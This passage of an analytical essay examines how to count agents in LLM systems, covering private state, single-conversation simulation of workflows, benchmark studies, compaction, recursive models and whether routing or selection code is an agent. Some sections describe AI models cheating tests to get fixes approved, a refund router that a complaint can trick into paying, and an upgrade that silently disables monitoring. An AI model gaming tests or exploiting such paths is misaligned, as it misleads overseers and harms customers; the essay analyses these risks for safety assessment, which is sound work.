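A better reply uses Goldberg's first requirement, under which it makes no difference whether s sits inside f or in a file, as long as no other context can read it. He writes that an agent whose state is accessible to another can be considered part of that other agent. In a second footnote he adds that a system with lasting but readable state is a single-agent system and may be the stronger design. For instance, a search agent that can read the coder's recent history can choose better search terms.

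The result of the test then depends on who can read the store. Suppose the reviewer writes notes, and the script saves them to a file between rounds. If only the script can open the file, the notes are private and there are two agents. If the script puts the file in the project folder, the coder's file-reading tool can open it, and there is one agent. The reviewer gets the same text either way. If the coder never opens the file, the system's output is also the same, so the change in file permissions affects only the number of agents counted.

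Access often affects behaviour, so this is less of a flaw than it looks. Goldberg describes two negotiating agents, each with a private range of acceptable offers. If the buyer could read the lowest price the seller would take, it would offer that price. A coder has less reason to read a reviewer's notes, although one trying to get its fix approved quickly might. An assessor who relies on this criterion should probably record both what each context could read and what it did read, since only the logs show whether a particular run used the access.

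"Private" can also only mean private from the other contexts. The script reads everything, because it carries everything.

### When one conversation can reproduce a workflow

Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, turn the idea of replacement into a mathematical claim. They study homogeneous workflows, in which every context uses the same model and only the prompts, tools and positions differ. Their Proposition 1 compares such a workflow with a single conversation that switches to the right role's system prompt at each step. It states that both give the same distribution of transcripts (complete records of messages and tool results) under three conditions:

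1. The side effects of tools are deterministic, so the same inputs always have the same effects.
2. The rule that chooses the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
3. The model picks its words by a deterministic rule, or both versions use the same random numbers.

A two-turn example shows why this is true. Let b be the model, p_C and p_R the coder's and reviewer's prompts, and h₀ the task.

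In the first turn, the routing rule reads h₀ and chooses the coder. In the workflow, the coder's context sends (p_C, h₀) to b. The single conversation sets its system prompt to p_C and also sends (p_C, h₀) to b. Because the model and input are the same, both versions get the same reply m₁ by condition 3. If m₁ requests a tool, both get the same result r₁ by condition 1. Both versions now have the history h₁ = (h₀, m₁, r₁).

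In the second turn, the routing rule reads h₁ and, by condition 2, nothing else. It therefore chooses the reviewer in both versions. Both send (p_R, h₁) to b, get the same reply m₂ and the same tool result r₂, and end with the same history h₂. In terms of probabilities, with u for the tools, both versions give

P(m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂ | h₀) = b(m₁ | p_C, h₀) · u(r₁ | h₀, m₁) · b(m₂ | p_R, h₁) · u(r₂ | h₁, m₂)

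Longer workflows repeat the second step. The formula also shows that condition 3 is stronger than necessary. If both versions sample at random with the same settings, individual runs will differ, but each factor, and therefore the distribution, stays the same.

The proof is sound but proves little. A model has no memory between calls, so two "agent instances" that send (p_C, h₀) and then (p_R, h₁) make exactly the same calls as one "agent" that sends both in that order, and the two setups differ only in their labels.

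The important assumption in the set-up is that every role receives the full history. In the running example, the script gives the reviewer only g(h₁), 2,000 tokens of code extracted from the 40,000-token history h₁. The reviewer's reply comes from b(m₂ | p_R, g(h₁)), while the single conversation would draw it from b(m₂ | p_R, h₁), and these distributions need not be equal. For example, the coder may have noticed during an abandoned attempt that an empty input crashes the program, and moved on because no test covered it. A reviewer with the full history can read about the fault, while the separate reviewer has to find it. On the other hand, the full history may contain the coder's confident explanation of why a bad line is safe, which may persuade a reviewer who reads it.

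We can repair the proposition by hiding everything in the single conversation except g(h₁) during the reviewer's turn and restoring it for the coder. The equality then holds again, but the conversation now keeps a separate text for each role. If the reviewer's text also carries over and contains anything the coder can't see, Goldberg would count two agents. The proposition therefore applies to contexts that share everything, which he would already count as one agent, but does not apply to private contexts.

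The software that Xu and colleagues built also differs from the proof in where it puts role prompts. It leaves earlier role prompts in place and appends the new one to the end of the conversation as a user message. On the second turn, the model reads the task, the coder's prompt, the coder's work and then the reviewer's prompt. In the proof, it reads the reviewer's prompt, the task and then the coder's work. Because the inputs differ, the proposition no longer guarantees the same output.

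They did this to save money. The server can keep the activations that later tokens will use in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them as the text grows. Each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the system prompt at the start makes the cached values for the rest of the text useless, while appending the prompt at the end preserves them. The exact version in the proof would therefore save very little, and the cheaper version in the software is only approximate.

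### What happened when researchers merged the contexts

Only experiments can show whether the approximation is good enough. Xu and colleagues took workflows from two automatic design methods, AFlow and their own OneFlow. Both methods search through possible workflows and keep those that score well on a sample of questions, and OneFlow also favours cheap workflows that suit a single conversation. The researchers ran each workflow both with separate calls and as one conversation, using GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. The abstract mentions seven benchmarks, but the description of the set-up lists eight. The results for single conversations cover the six benchmarks below and TravelPlanner, a planning task with tools. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs, followed by the cost in US dollars.

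| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 ($0.20) | 91.1 ($0.20) | 91.6 ($0.03) | 92.1 ($0.02) |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 ($0.39) | 78.8 ($0.28) | 81.1 ($0.07) | 81.4 ($0.06) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 ($1.13) | 92.9 ($0.70) | 93.0 ($0.62) | 93.3 ($0.39) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 ($2.34) | 53.8 ($2.04) | 53.4 ($0.82) | 54.1 ($0.68) |
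| HotpotQA (questions on texts) | 72.1 ($1.44) | 68.4 ($0.53) | 73.5 ($0.28) | 73.5 ($0.28) |
| DROP (questions on texts) | 83.1 ($0.77) | 81.1 ($0.35) | 81.1 ($0.32) | 81.7 ($0.28) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a single agent matches or slightly exceeds the separate agents. That is fair for OneFlow's workflows, which never scored lower with a single agent. AFlow's workflows scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, and the 3.7-point drop on HotpotQA is much larger than the variation between runs. On TravelPlanner, both workflows kept their success rate at a lower cost.

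Across the six benchmarks, the cost fell from $6.28 to $4.09 for AFlow and from $2.14 to $1.71 for OneFlow. These savings are estimates that assume an ideal cache, because the researchers reached GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface and could not control its cache. They measured real speed with a small open model, Qwen-3 8B, on HumanEval. AFlow's average time per problem fell only slightly, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds. AFlow's score rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

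If merging had left the model's inputs unchanged, the scores should hardly have moved. Xu and colleagues attribute OneFlow's small gains to the extra context that each role can see. So the experiments show that one conversation can often perform about as well as several, but not that it works in the same way.

Xu and colleagues also ran a pilot with workflows that mix GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that these mostly scored no better than the best single-model workflow. They argue that a single LLM cannot reproduce a mixed workflow because different models can't share a cache. The lack of a shared cache is a good reason to expect higher costs, but it is a poor reason to count more agents, since a loop can send the same history to two models in turn. Goldberg sees no reason to tie an agent to one model.

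Other researchers have compared single agents with multi-agent designs in general, without merging a particular workflow's contexts into one. The hard part is giving both sides equal resources. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six multi-agent workflows against a single controller on ten benchmarks, with 3,302 questions per run and three runs each. All of them used GPT-4.1 with the same limits on steps per execution, but the workflows could start different numbers of executions, so their token use varied widely. The controller answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. One workflow, EvoAgent, reached 79.7% with 1.27 times the controller's tokens, and the other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%. ChatEval used 4.34 times the controller's tokens but scored slightly lower overall.

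The ranking changed with the task and the model. On GAIA, a set of research tasks with tools, a workflow called Jarvis scored 46.7% and the controller 37.6% with GPT-4.1. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis scored 26.1% and the controller 30.9%. Each figure comes from one run.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found an even wider spread across 260 combinations of model, task and design. They matched the maximum number of reasoning steps but, again, didn't fix the number of tokens. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents had an average success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning game based on Minecraft, independent agents averaged 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. The execution records suggest that subagents helped on the financial task because they could look into different sources in parallel. In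 the game, a single agent made an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it, while the group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) came closer to equal budgets. They capped the thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and split the cap among the agents in each group, though the models often used less than the cap allowed. Each question required connecting several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best multi-agent design 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were closer, at 42.6% and 42.3%. The groups did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because they consider 100 tokens too few for useful reasoning.

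Tran and Kiela also explain why one context should have an advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents produce from it. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone with C could always write M and then answer from it, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models read long texts imperfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the group that worked step by step did better than the single agent. The inequality also assumes that everything in M came from C. It doesn't apply if a subagent finds something on the web that the single context never sees.

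The main results of all these studies come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so stronger models may benefit less from being grouped on the same tasks. This may not hold for longer tasks.

### What equal scores leave open

These comparisons depend on how one agent is defined. The "single" controller of Fu and colleagues can delegate web research to a search helper with its own limit of ten steps. Weber, who counts prompt-and-response components, would presumably call that two agents. Kim and colleagues define a single agent as one loop controlled by one LLM instance, including loops in which the model criticises its own work.

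The decision can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with a rule based on threads. A thread is a series of calls that read only the task and the thread's own earlier outputs, and a system counts as "more agents" only if some call can read another thread's output. The step-by-step group that Tran and Kiela use as their main multi-agent design is a single thread by this rule. Excluding it moves the average difference in their study from 0.7 points against the multi-agent groups to 0.2 points in favour of them. Both differences are tiny, but since the count can change which side scores higher, it would be circular to use the scores to decide the count.

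Systems with nearly equal average scores can also behave very differently. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, two multi-agent workflows, LLM-Debate and ChatEval, had almost the same overall score, 74.7% and 74.9%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, LLM-Debate scored 27.8% and ChatEval 4.4%. On a test of following instructions exactly, LLM-Debate scored 53.2% and ChatEval 85.3%. Tran and Kiela's error analysis shows something similar for individual questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent, the step-by-step group or both solved 461 questions, and on 196 of these only one of the two was right.

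If one context can replace two and give identical answers to every question, the task did not need two agents, but the original system may still have had two. One accountant may do the same work as a firm of three, yet the firm still has three people who can each be bribed separately. A benchmark records only final answers, while an assessor may care about what information each context had, or whether the reviewer would have objected to a fault that no benchmark question contained.

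In some cases a difference in scores is more informative. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which together favoured the right one. After three rounds of debate, the group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of cases.

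The result changed by 74 points because the single call had evidence that no member of the group had at the start, so this isn't simply another win for single agents. The five contexts shared a model and could communicate freely, but they held different information. Stronger models might share more of their information, so the gap probably won't be the same size for them.

### A run that continues from its own summary

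Long runs eventually fill the context. Many products then compact it by replacing the history with a shorter version so the run can continue. Waites describes one method, in which a second process monitors the agent's token use. When use passes 150,000 tokens, the process pauses the agent, copies its memory, has an LLM summarize it, replaces the memory with the summary and resumes the agent.

Waites tested this with the threshold set to zero, so that a single message triggered a compaction. He then asked the agent whether it had experienced one, and it answered no. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but it said the summary was a briefing the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. The agent had no record of a time before the summary, so nothing in its context contradicted that explanation. When Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far,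 the same model with the same prompts answered correctly.

The proof by Xu and colleagues works because both versions send the model the same text, so it would cover a summary only if both versions used it. They write that deterministic summaries leave their proposition applicable as long as they preserve the routing decisions, but that condition isn't enough. A run that continues from a summary can behave quite differently from one that kept its full history, which raises the question of whether the context after the summary is still the same agent. Waites gives the example of a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. If the summary keeps only the sport, the chatbot may later give betting tips. His remedy is to let the agent or the user pin important text so that it survives word for word.

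In a compaction, as when the script hands the reviewer 2,000 tokens of the coder's 40,000, a small extract of one context becomes the start of another on the same model. Goldberg's criterion still separates the two cases. The coder's context continues alongside the reviewer's, so two contexts can hold private state at the same time. After a compaction, the old context is gone and only the new one continues, so there is one agent at every moment. The process that writes the summary starts afresh each time and is therefore a tool, even though it reads the agent's whole context.

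If the software also continues the old context, there are two agents from then on. They share a past, but each then collects state that the other can't read.

The criterion counts agents at a single moment and does not cover whether an agent stays the same one over time. For many purposes, a run can count as the same agent before and after compaction, since it keeps its task, tools and permissions. But if an investigator wants to know what the agent knew before the compaction, the logs from that time are much better evidence than asking the agent afterwards, which may produce a confident but false account.

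### Models that call themselves on pieces of the input

A recursive language model handles an input too long for one context. The software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The first context, called the root, receives the question but not the input. It writes code that searches the variable, cuts out pieces and calls the same model on each piece with an instruction. The answers are returned as variables, which the root can print, combine or pass to new calls. A context that receives a piece may be allowed to cut it up and call the model again.

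Suppose the input is a server log of one million tokens and the question is when an intruder first got in. The root splits the log into 20 pieces of 50,000 tokens and calls the model on each piece in a separate context, to report anything suspicious in at most 100 tokens. The root then reads the reports, which total at most 2,000 tokens, and answers the question. The system uses 21 contexts and one model, and no context reads the whole log.

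By Goldberg's criterion, this is one agent. Each call starts with an empty history and returns a value, like the function calls he describes. The variables persist, but the root can read all of them, so they aren't private from it. The count would change if the software let a called context keep its own history for later calls and hid that history from the root.

The same system belongs under "more agents" by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, because the root reads what other threads wrote. The simulation proposition does not cover this system, because its proof is about contexts that share one history. Here each of the 20 contexts reads a different piece of the log, and the root reads none of the pieces. A single conversation with the whole log would be a different system, and it might not fit into the model's context.

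So a system can be one agent by the test of private state and still be impossible to replace with one context. In the log example, if the intruder's first step appears in piece 3 and looks harmless unless it is read alongside a line in piece 17, all 20 reports may leave it out. The root has access to every piece and could find the connection by searching both for the same address. But it has read only the reports, which may give it no reason to run that search.

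## Deciding whether the intermediary code is an agent

In the log example, the result depends partly on how the code splits the log. If the code first sorted the lines by network address, the two traces of the intruder would probably land in the same piece, and the context that read it could connect them, even with the same model and prompts. Since ordinary code can change the outcome this much, anyone counting agents has to decide how to classify the code.

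### The jobs that intermediary code does

The simplest code passes text along unchanged, as the script does when it puts the reviewer's verdict into the coder's context. Unless it fails, such code only connects the two contexts.

Other code reformats or shortens the text. The script passes the reviewer only 2,000 of the coder's 40,000 tokens, so whoever wrote the extraction step determined which faults the reviewer can find. Even adding fixed text can affect a model's performance. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the risks of software built around LLMs, gives the example of code that improves performance by appending "Let's think step by step" to every question.

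Routing code uses fixed rules to determine what happens next. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0*, which introduces a new version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), gives the example of a refund process. Code fetches a customer's purchase history, and an LLM context, which is instructed to answer exactly "true" or "false", checks the complaint against company policy. A short routing function then sends the case to the refund tool or closes the ticket.

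The function looks for the letters "true" anywhere in the answer. If the context writes "It is not true that this customer qualifies", against its instructions, the code issues the refund. A complaint can also trigger a refund if it gets the context to answer "true". Google argues that such workflows limit prompt injection, in which hostile text in the input takes over the model, because the software has no path to an unauthorised action. Here, however, the complaint reaches the refund tool by an authorised path.

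Some code selects among several outputs by a score. Code can also select text before a context reads anything. In the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation, as Weber describes it, code compares the user's question with stored passages by numerical similarity and puts the closest ones into the prompt, without involving the LLM in the choice.

Code that stores text lets contexts affect each other without exchanging messages directly, even if they never run at the same time. The code also determines which text is kept, for instance by deleting old notes when a file is full. People don't always intend the code to be used this way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board.

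Finally, code can leave the decision to an LLM. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, one context can choose to hand a task to another with a different prompt and different tools, as Willison (2025) explains in *OpenAI Agents SDK*. The code only carries out the transfer, so an analyst who has already counted the context that chose it shouldn't count the code as a second decision-maker.

### Whether the code would adapt

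*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

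Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise, which gives its position (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a payoff of 1 for finding it (U). If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

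0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

An ordinary causal graph of this example is D → X → U. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the rule that produces it. The rules in this example are the mouse's decision rule (M_D), the slipperiness of the ice (M_X) and the placement of the cheese (M_U). The experimenter changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow from the changed rule to any rule that changes in response. Arrows run from M_X and M_U to M_D because the mouse's best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese.

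Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the experimenter makes the payoff independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's choice affect nothing, the mouse stops responding to the cheese as well, so it had been responding for the sake of its choice's consequences. The method labels U a goal and D a decision that serves it. Decisions and goals linked in this way belong to one agent.

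A thermostat fails this test. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

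Most intermediary code resembles the thermostat. If an error in the delivery software sends users the fixes the reviewer rejected, the script will keep carrying verdicts and stopping after five rounds until a person notices and rewrites it.

However, code can pass the test without an LLM. Suppose a router can send work to either of two reviewers. It records how often users later find faults in the fixes each one approved, and it sends more work to the better one. If a model update made the other reviewer better, the router would shift work to that reviewer without anyone editing its code.

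An LLM orchestrator may also count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt once they know that their actions have new consequences, and telling them is easy. An orchestrator with frozen weights can likewise read in its context that a search service now returns outdated pages and switch to another. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular orchestrator does this. The method's guarantee of a correct result assumes that agents choose optimally, so an LLM that doesn't adapt may still be an agent that chose badly.

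### The actor and the critic

The same paper gives an example where leaving out a seemingly mechanical part leads to a wrong safety conclusion. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action and an actor chooses an action based on those estimates. Suppose the critic estimates 5 for one action and 3 for another. The actor takes the first, and the real reward is 4. The actor's payoff is the critic's estimate for the action it took, 5. The critic's payoff is the negative squared error of that estimate, −(4 − 5)² = −1, so the critic does best when its estimates are accurate.

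If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic's ratings change. The actor's rule changes only if those ratings change. The method finds two decisions that serve different goals, and therefore two agents.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had questioned this type of analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram of the system shows only the critic as an agent. That diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, but in practice it tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' method produces the diagram with two agents. They also accept a coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent and reveals both incentives directly. So either count can be acceptable, but an analyst can't safely treat an adaptive part as fixed machinery.

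They acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. The method also merges agents that share a payoff. In their example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and the method assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they consider a mistake. If a learning router and the coder both worked only towards an approved fix, the method might merge them too.

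### Predicting the code and watching it run

Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, as Kenton and colleagues summarise it, a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. How useful this is depends on what other ways there are to predict the behaviour. Anyone who can read a twenty-line routing function can predict it exactly, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. A product with many contexts and scripts is too complicated to predict by reading it, so "it tries to get the tests to pass" may be the best available summary of what it does.

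Orseau and colleagues formalised a similar idea in 2018 by asking whether an objective gives a compressed description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with very few possible actions already has a description too short to compress. Google's refund router, for example, has only two possible outputs. Kenton and colleagues also object that the rock in the pipe could pass the test by accident, because the test is based only on what a system does, not on what it would do in other circumstances.

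Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, offer a test that depends more on how the software runs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects errors as a person types might pass.

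Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat is an agent under their 1996 definition, which allows a designer to build in the agenda. The causal test from Kenton and colleagues requires a system to adapt when its actions have new effects. The script between the coder and the reviewer is therefore a borderline case. It runs for up to five rounds, and each verdict it delivers affects the next code change it receives. If "get an approved fix within five rounds" counts as an agenda, the script is an agent by the 1996 definition, though it would fail the causal test.

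They are less willing to count steps in a chain as agents. If only the lowest layer of a system senses and only the highest acts, they think the layers are unlikely to be separate agents. Code that shortens text in the middle of a pipeline fits this description quite well.

| Kind of code | Causal definition | Intentional stance | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries text unchanged | No | Adds nothing | No for a single delivery; arguably yes for a loop |
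| Reformats or shortens text | No | Adds nothing if the code is readable | Usually no |
| Routes by fixed rules | No | Adds little | No for a single call; arguably yes for a loop |
| Routes by rules that it updates from results | Yes | Often useful | Yes, if it keeps running |
| Selects by a score | Not the script alone; sometimes the whole system | Useful for the whole system | No for one batch; arguably yes if each choice affects the next batch |
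| Stores text for others | No | Adds nothing | No for a passive file; arguably yes for a program that keeps reorganising it |
| Asks an LLM to decide | Often, but the LLM context does the adapting | Often useful | Often, if the context keeps running and sees the results |

### Keeping the best of 64 outputs

Selection by a score is the hardest case. Suppose the product runs the coder 64 times on the same bug, in separate contexts. A program scores each fix, and a script returns the one with the highest score. In each context, the coder tries to fix the bug and has no information about the other runs or the selection.

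Let the percentile of a fix be the share of the coder's possible fixes that would score lower. If there are no ties, a single fix is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of 64 falls below a level u only if all 64 do, which has probability u⁶⁴. The average percentile of the best fix is then

64 / (64 + 1) ≈ 0.985

or about the 98th percentile. A single context reaches that level roughly once in 65 attempts. The calculation assumes that the 64 outputs are independent. If the model gave the same answer every time, selection would achieve nothing.

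The percentile measures the score, which may differ from quality. Suppose one fix in 100 cheats by recognising the tests and returning the expected answers, and that cheating always gets the top score. An assessor who examines contexts one at a time will find cheating in 1% of them. But the product returns a cheating fix whenever at least one of the 64 cheats, which has probability

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

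So the product cheats on almost half of its tasks, although no context has become more likely to cheat.

The script alone fails the causal test, although it closely resembles the actor in the actor-critic system in that both take the option with the highest number. If the actor's trainers began to reward it for choosing low-rated actions, it would learn to do that, while the script would keep returning the top-scoring option.

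The whole product may satisfy the causal definition, depending on how the scorer works. Suppose the customer's server uses either an old or a new version of a library, and the coder contexts can't tell which. About half write a fix for the old version, and the rest write one for the new version. If the scorer runs every fix on a copy of the server, the script will almost certainly return one that works with the installed version. If the customer then updates the server, the product starts to return fixes for the new version, even though the prompts, weights and script haven't changed. This satisfies the definition if the product's output is the decision and a working fix is the goal. If the scorer only checked fixes against a fixed list of style rules, the product wouldn't adapt to the update.

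People could attribute the selection to the script, its author or the whole system. The script carries out the selection, and without it the product would go back to returning average fixes, so the script is a good place to intervene. But it is a poor candidate for the owner of a goal, because it would keep returning the top-scoring fix even after the score stopped measuring anything useful.

The author chose the score and the number 64, and would presumably change them if customers complained. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat supports including the author, as does any inquiry into who is responsible. But authors may not know what they are selecting for. *Scaffolded LLMs* argues similarly that open-source programmers may believe they favour useful systems, but the systems that spread are those that other programmers copy, for whatever reason. The author can also be part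 of the system. In a recursive language model, the root context writes the code that cuts up the input, and it could also write code that selects among the answers.

Attributing the selection to the whole system works best for predicting what customers will receive. The 47% cheating rate appears only when the contexts, the scorer and the script run together, so an assessor has to test them together.

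### Three opposing views

One can argue that intermediary code is only a channel. Everything the script passes on came from a context or a tool, and a person fixed its rules, which anyone can read, before the task began. If we count the script as an agent, we may have to count the operating system and the network too. Franklin and Graesser raise this problem against Russell and Norvig's definition, under which every program is an agent if we treat its input as sensing and its output as acting. Weber avoids this problem by requiring a prompt and a response.

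The channel view is right about code that carries text unchanged, and right that selection adds little information. A choice among 64 alternatives carries at most 6 bits (log₂ 64), far less than a code change contains. But that choice is enough to raise the cheating rate from 1% to 47%, so an assessor can't ignore selection by the channel.

Vishnyakova takes nearly the opposite view, that the software is the agent and the LLM is a component. One reason to agree with her is that, after many steps, most of what the model reads is text the software put there. Her example is a long reply from a bank's system, which stays in the context through all later steps, relevant or not, unless the software isolates it.

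Her view fits the refund process well. A human clerk could replace the context that checks the policy, and the process would hardly change. Her view fits the coder less well, because the coder's loop is much the same for every bug and the model chooses which file to open next. If the model returned random text, the loop would keep running but nothing in the system would work towards a fix.

The third view enlarges the unit further. Park and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town in which separate instances of GPT-3.5 controlled the inhabitants. *Scaffolded LLMs* suggests that the entire town could count as a single scaffolded LLM, which Millidge defines as a program wrapped around an LLM that chains its calls together. There is a good case for this, because one piece of software passes the text of conversations between the inhabitants, and its operator could pause or copy the whole town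 at once. The essay also speculates that people could give such a community a task and use its answers to control a larger agent.

But one scaffolded LLM is not necessarily one agent. The essay uses "language agent" only for a system that has scaffolding for agent-like behaviour and uses it for that purpose. Its simplest example of a scaffolded LLM, in which code appends a sentence to a question, is not an agent.

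Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy, a program that looked after a Unix file system, as both one agent and a multi-agent system. One part of Sumpy wandered through the files, others compressed them or backed them up, and another put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Sumpy is a multi-agent system because each part could sense and act, and it is one agent because the whole maintained the file system. The town's inhabitants also sense and act, but the town as a whole has no task and nothing outside itself to act on. It would be a better candidate for a single agent if someone gave it a task.

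### What frameworks call fixed control flow

Developers often count agents by their framework's definitions. In an earlier scheme for ADK, Google described multi-agent systems as combinations of LLM agents, "workflow agents" and custom agents. A workflow agent runs other agents in sequence, in parallel or in a loop. Google's *Template agent workflows* explains that it follows predefined logic and doesn't consult a model about the order. If a developer put the coder and the reviewer inside a LoopAgent, the system would have three agents under this scheme, one of them fixed code.

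Google has since changed the scheme. According to Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0*, ADK now treats agents, tools and functions as nodes in a graph. Version 2.0 reached general release for Python in May 2026, for Go in June and for TypeScript in August. The TypeScript version still runs a LoopAgent but logs a deprecation warning, and Google suggests writing the loop as a graph instead. A developer who does so has two agents and a workflow, which is one agent fewer than before, although the product can behave exactly the same.

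Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* still uses the old vocabulary in a code sample that creates a workflow and stores it under the name "root_agent".

In its Agent Framework, Microsoft calls the steps of a workflow "executors", whether they are AI agents or custom logic, which avoids the question of whether the code is an agent. Microsoft also describes a spectrum from systems in which the model controls everything to systems in which code does. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the three core components of an agent, so a fixed loop without a model would not qualify.

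These names reflect engineering convenience more than any of the three tests. Google moved routing into code to make it cheaper and more predictable. In an illustrative benchmark with simulated tool responses, the refund workflow used 2,265 tokens per run, compared with 5,152 for a single LLM context with all the tools.

The move to ADK 2.0 also shows why assessors should keep track of code that nobody counts as an agent. In the Python version, some developers had added monitoring by overriding the method that runs an agent. Google warns that the new engine silently ignores such overrides, so a company could lose its monitoring by upgrading, even if it kept every model and prompt the same.

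### When to list the code

The causal definition gives the most useful rule for a safety analysis, because it separates code that can change its behaviour by itself from code that changes only when someone edits it. An assessor should list a piece of code as an agent if two conditions hold:

1. Its rule for choosing outputs changes when those outputs have different effects, without anyone rewriting it.
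2. The change does not come from an LLM context that is already on the list.

The router that learns which reviewer is better meets both conditions, but code that gets its instructions from an LLM orchestrator fails the second. If the contexts and the code adapt only in combination, as in the example with the two library versions, the assessor should describe the whole product as one agent and not count the script as another agent inside it.

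All other intermediary code belongs on the list as a mechanism. To decide how closely to examine it, the assessor can replace it with a neutral version and see how much the results change. For example, the script could return one of the 64 fixes at random, or give the reviewer the coder's full history instead of an extract. If the results hardly change, it is probably enough to check that the code works and find out who can edit it. If they change a lot, the assessor should record what the code tends to select and test the system with the code in place. Code that runs in a loop also needs tests over many rounds, because its effects can build up even if its rule never changes.

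By this rule, the script between the coder and the reviewer is a mechanism and does not count as an agent. Its extraction step still needs a separate test. The assessor could plant a fault that is visible only in the 38,000 tokens the script leaves out and check whether any part of the product detects it.

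## Deciding when communication turns several agents into one

The script could remove this blind spot by giving the reviewer all 40,000 tokens. The two contexts would then hold nearly the same information, so they might count as one agent. Team decision theory, which studies decision-makers with the same payoff but different information, has an exact version of the idea that parts merge once they communicate enough. That version holds only under conditions that LLM systems rarely meet in full.

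### The free-communication result

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, defined the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It describes m agents that act in steps, and it consists of:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state
- for each agent i, a set of actions aⁱ and a set of observations oⁱ
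- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take these actions
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′), the probability of what each agent then observes
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), a single reward for the whole team
- T, the number of steps

Each agent has a policy that maps its own observations so far to its next action, and the goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. In the running example, the state includes every fault in the code, found or not. The coder observes files and test results, the reviewer observes the extracted change, and the reward could be 1 for a fix that works. If m = 1, the definition reduces to an ordinary POMDP, which has a single agent with incomplete information.

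Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, added messages. In each step, the agents observe, then send messages, then act. Their result needs the following conditions:

- The members have one reward function and no private goals.
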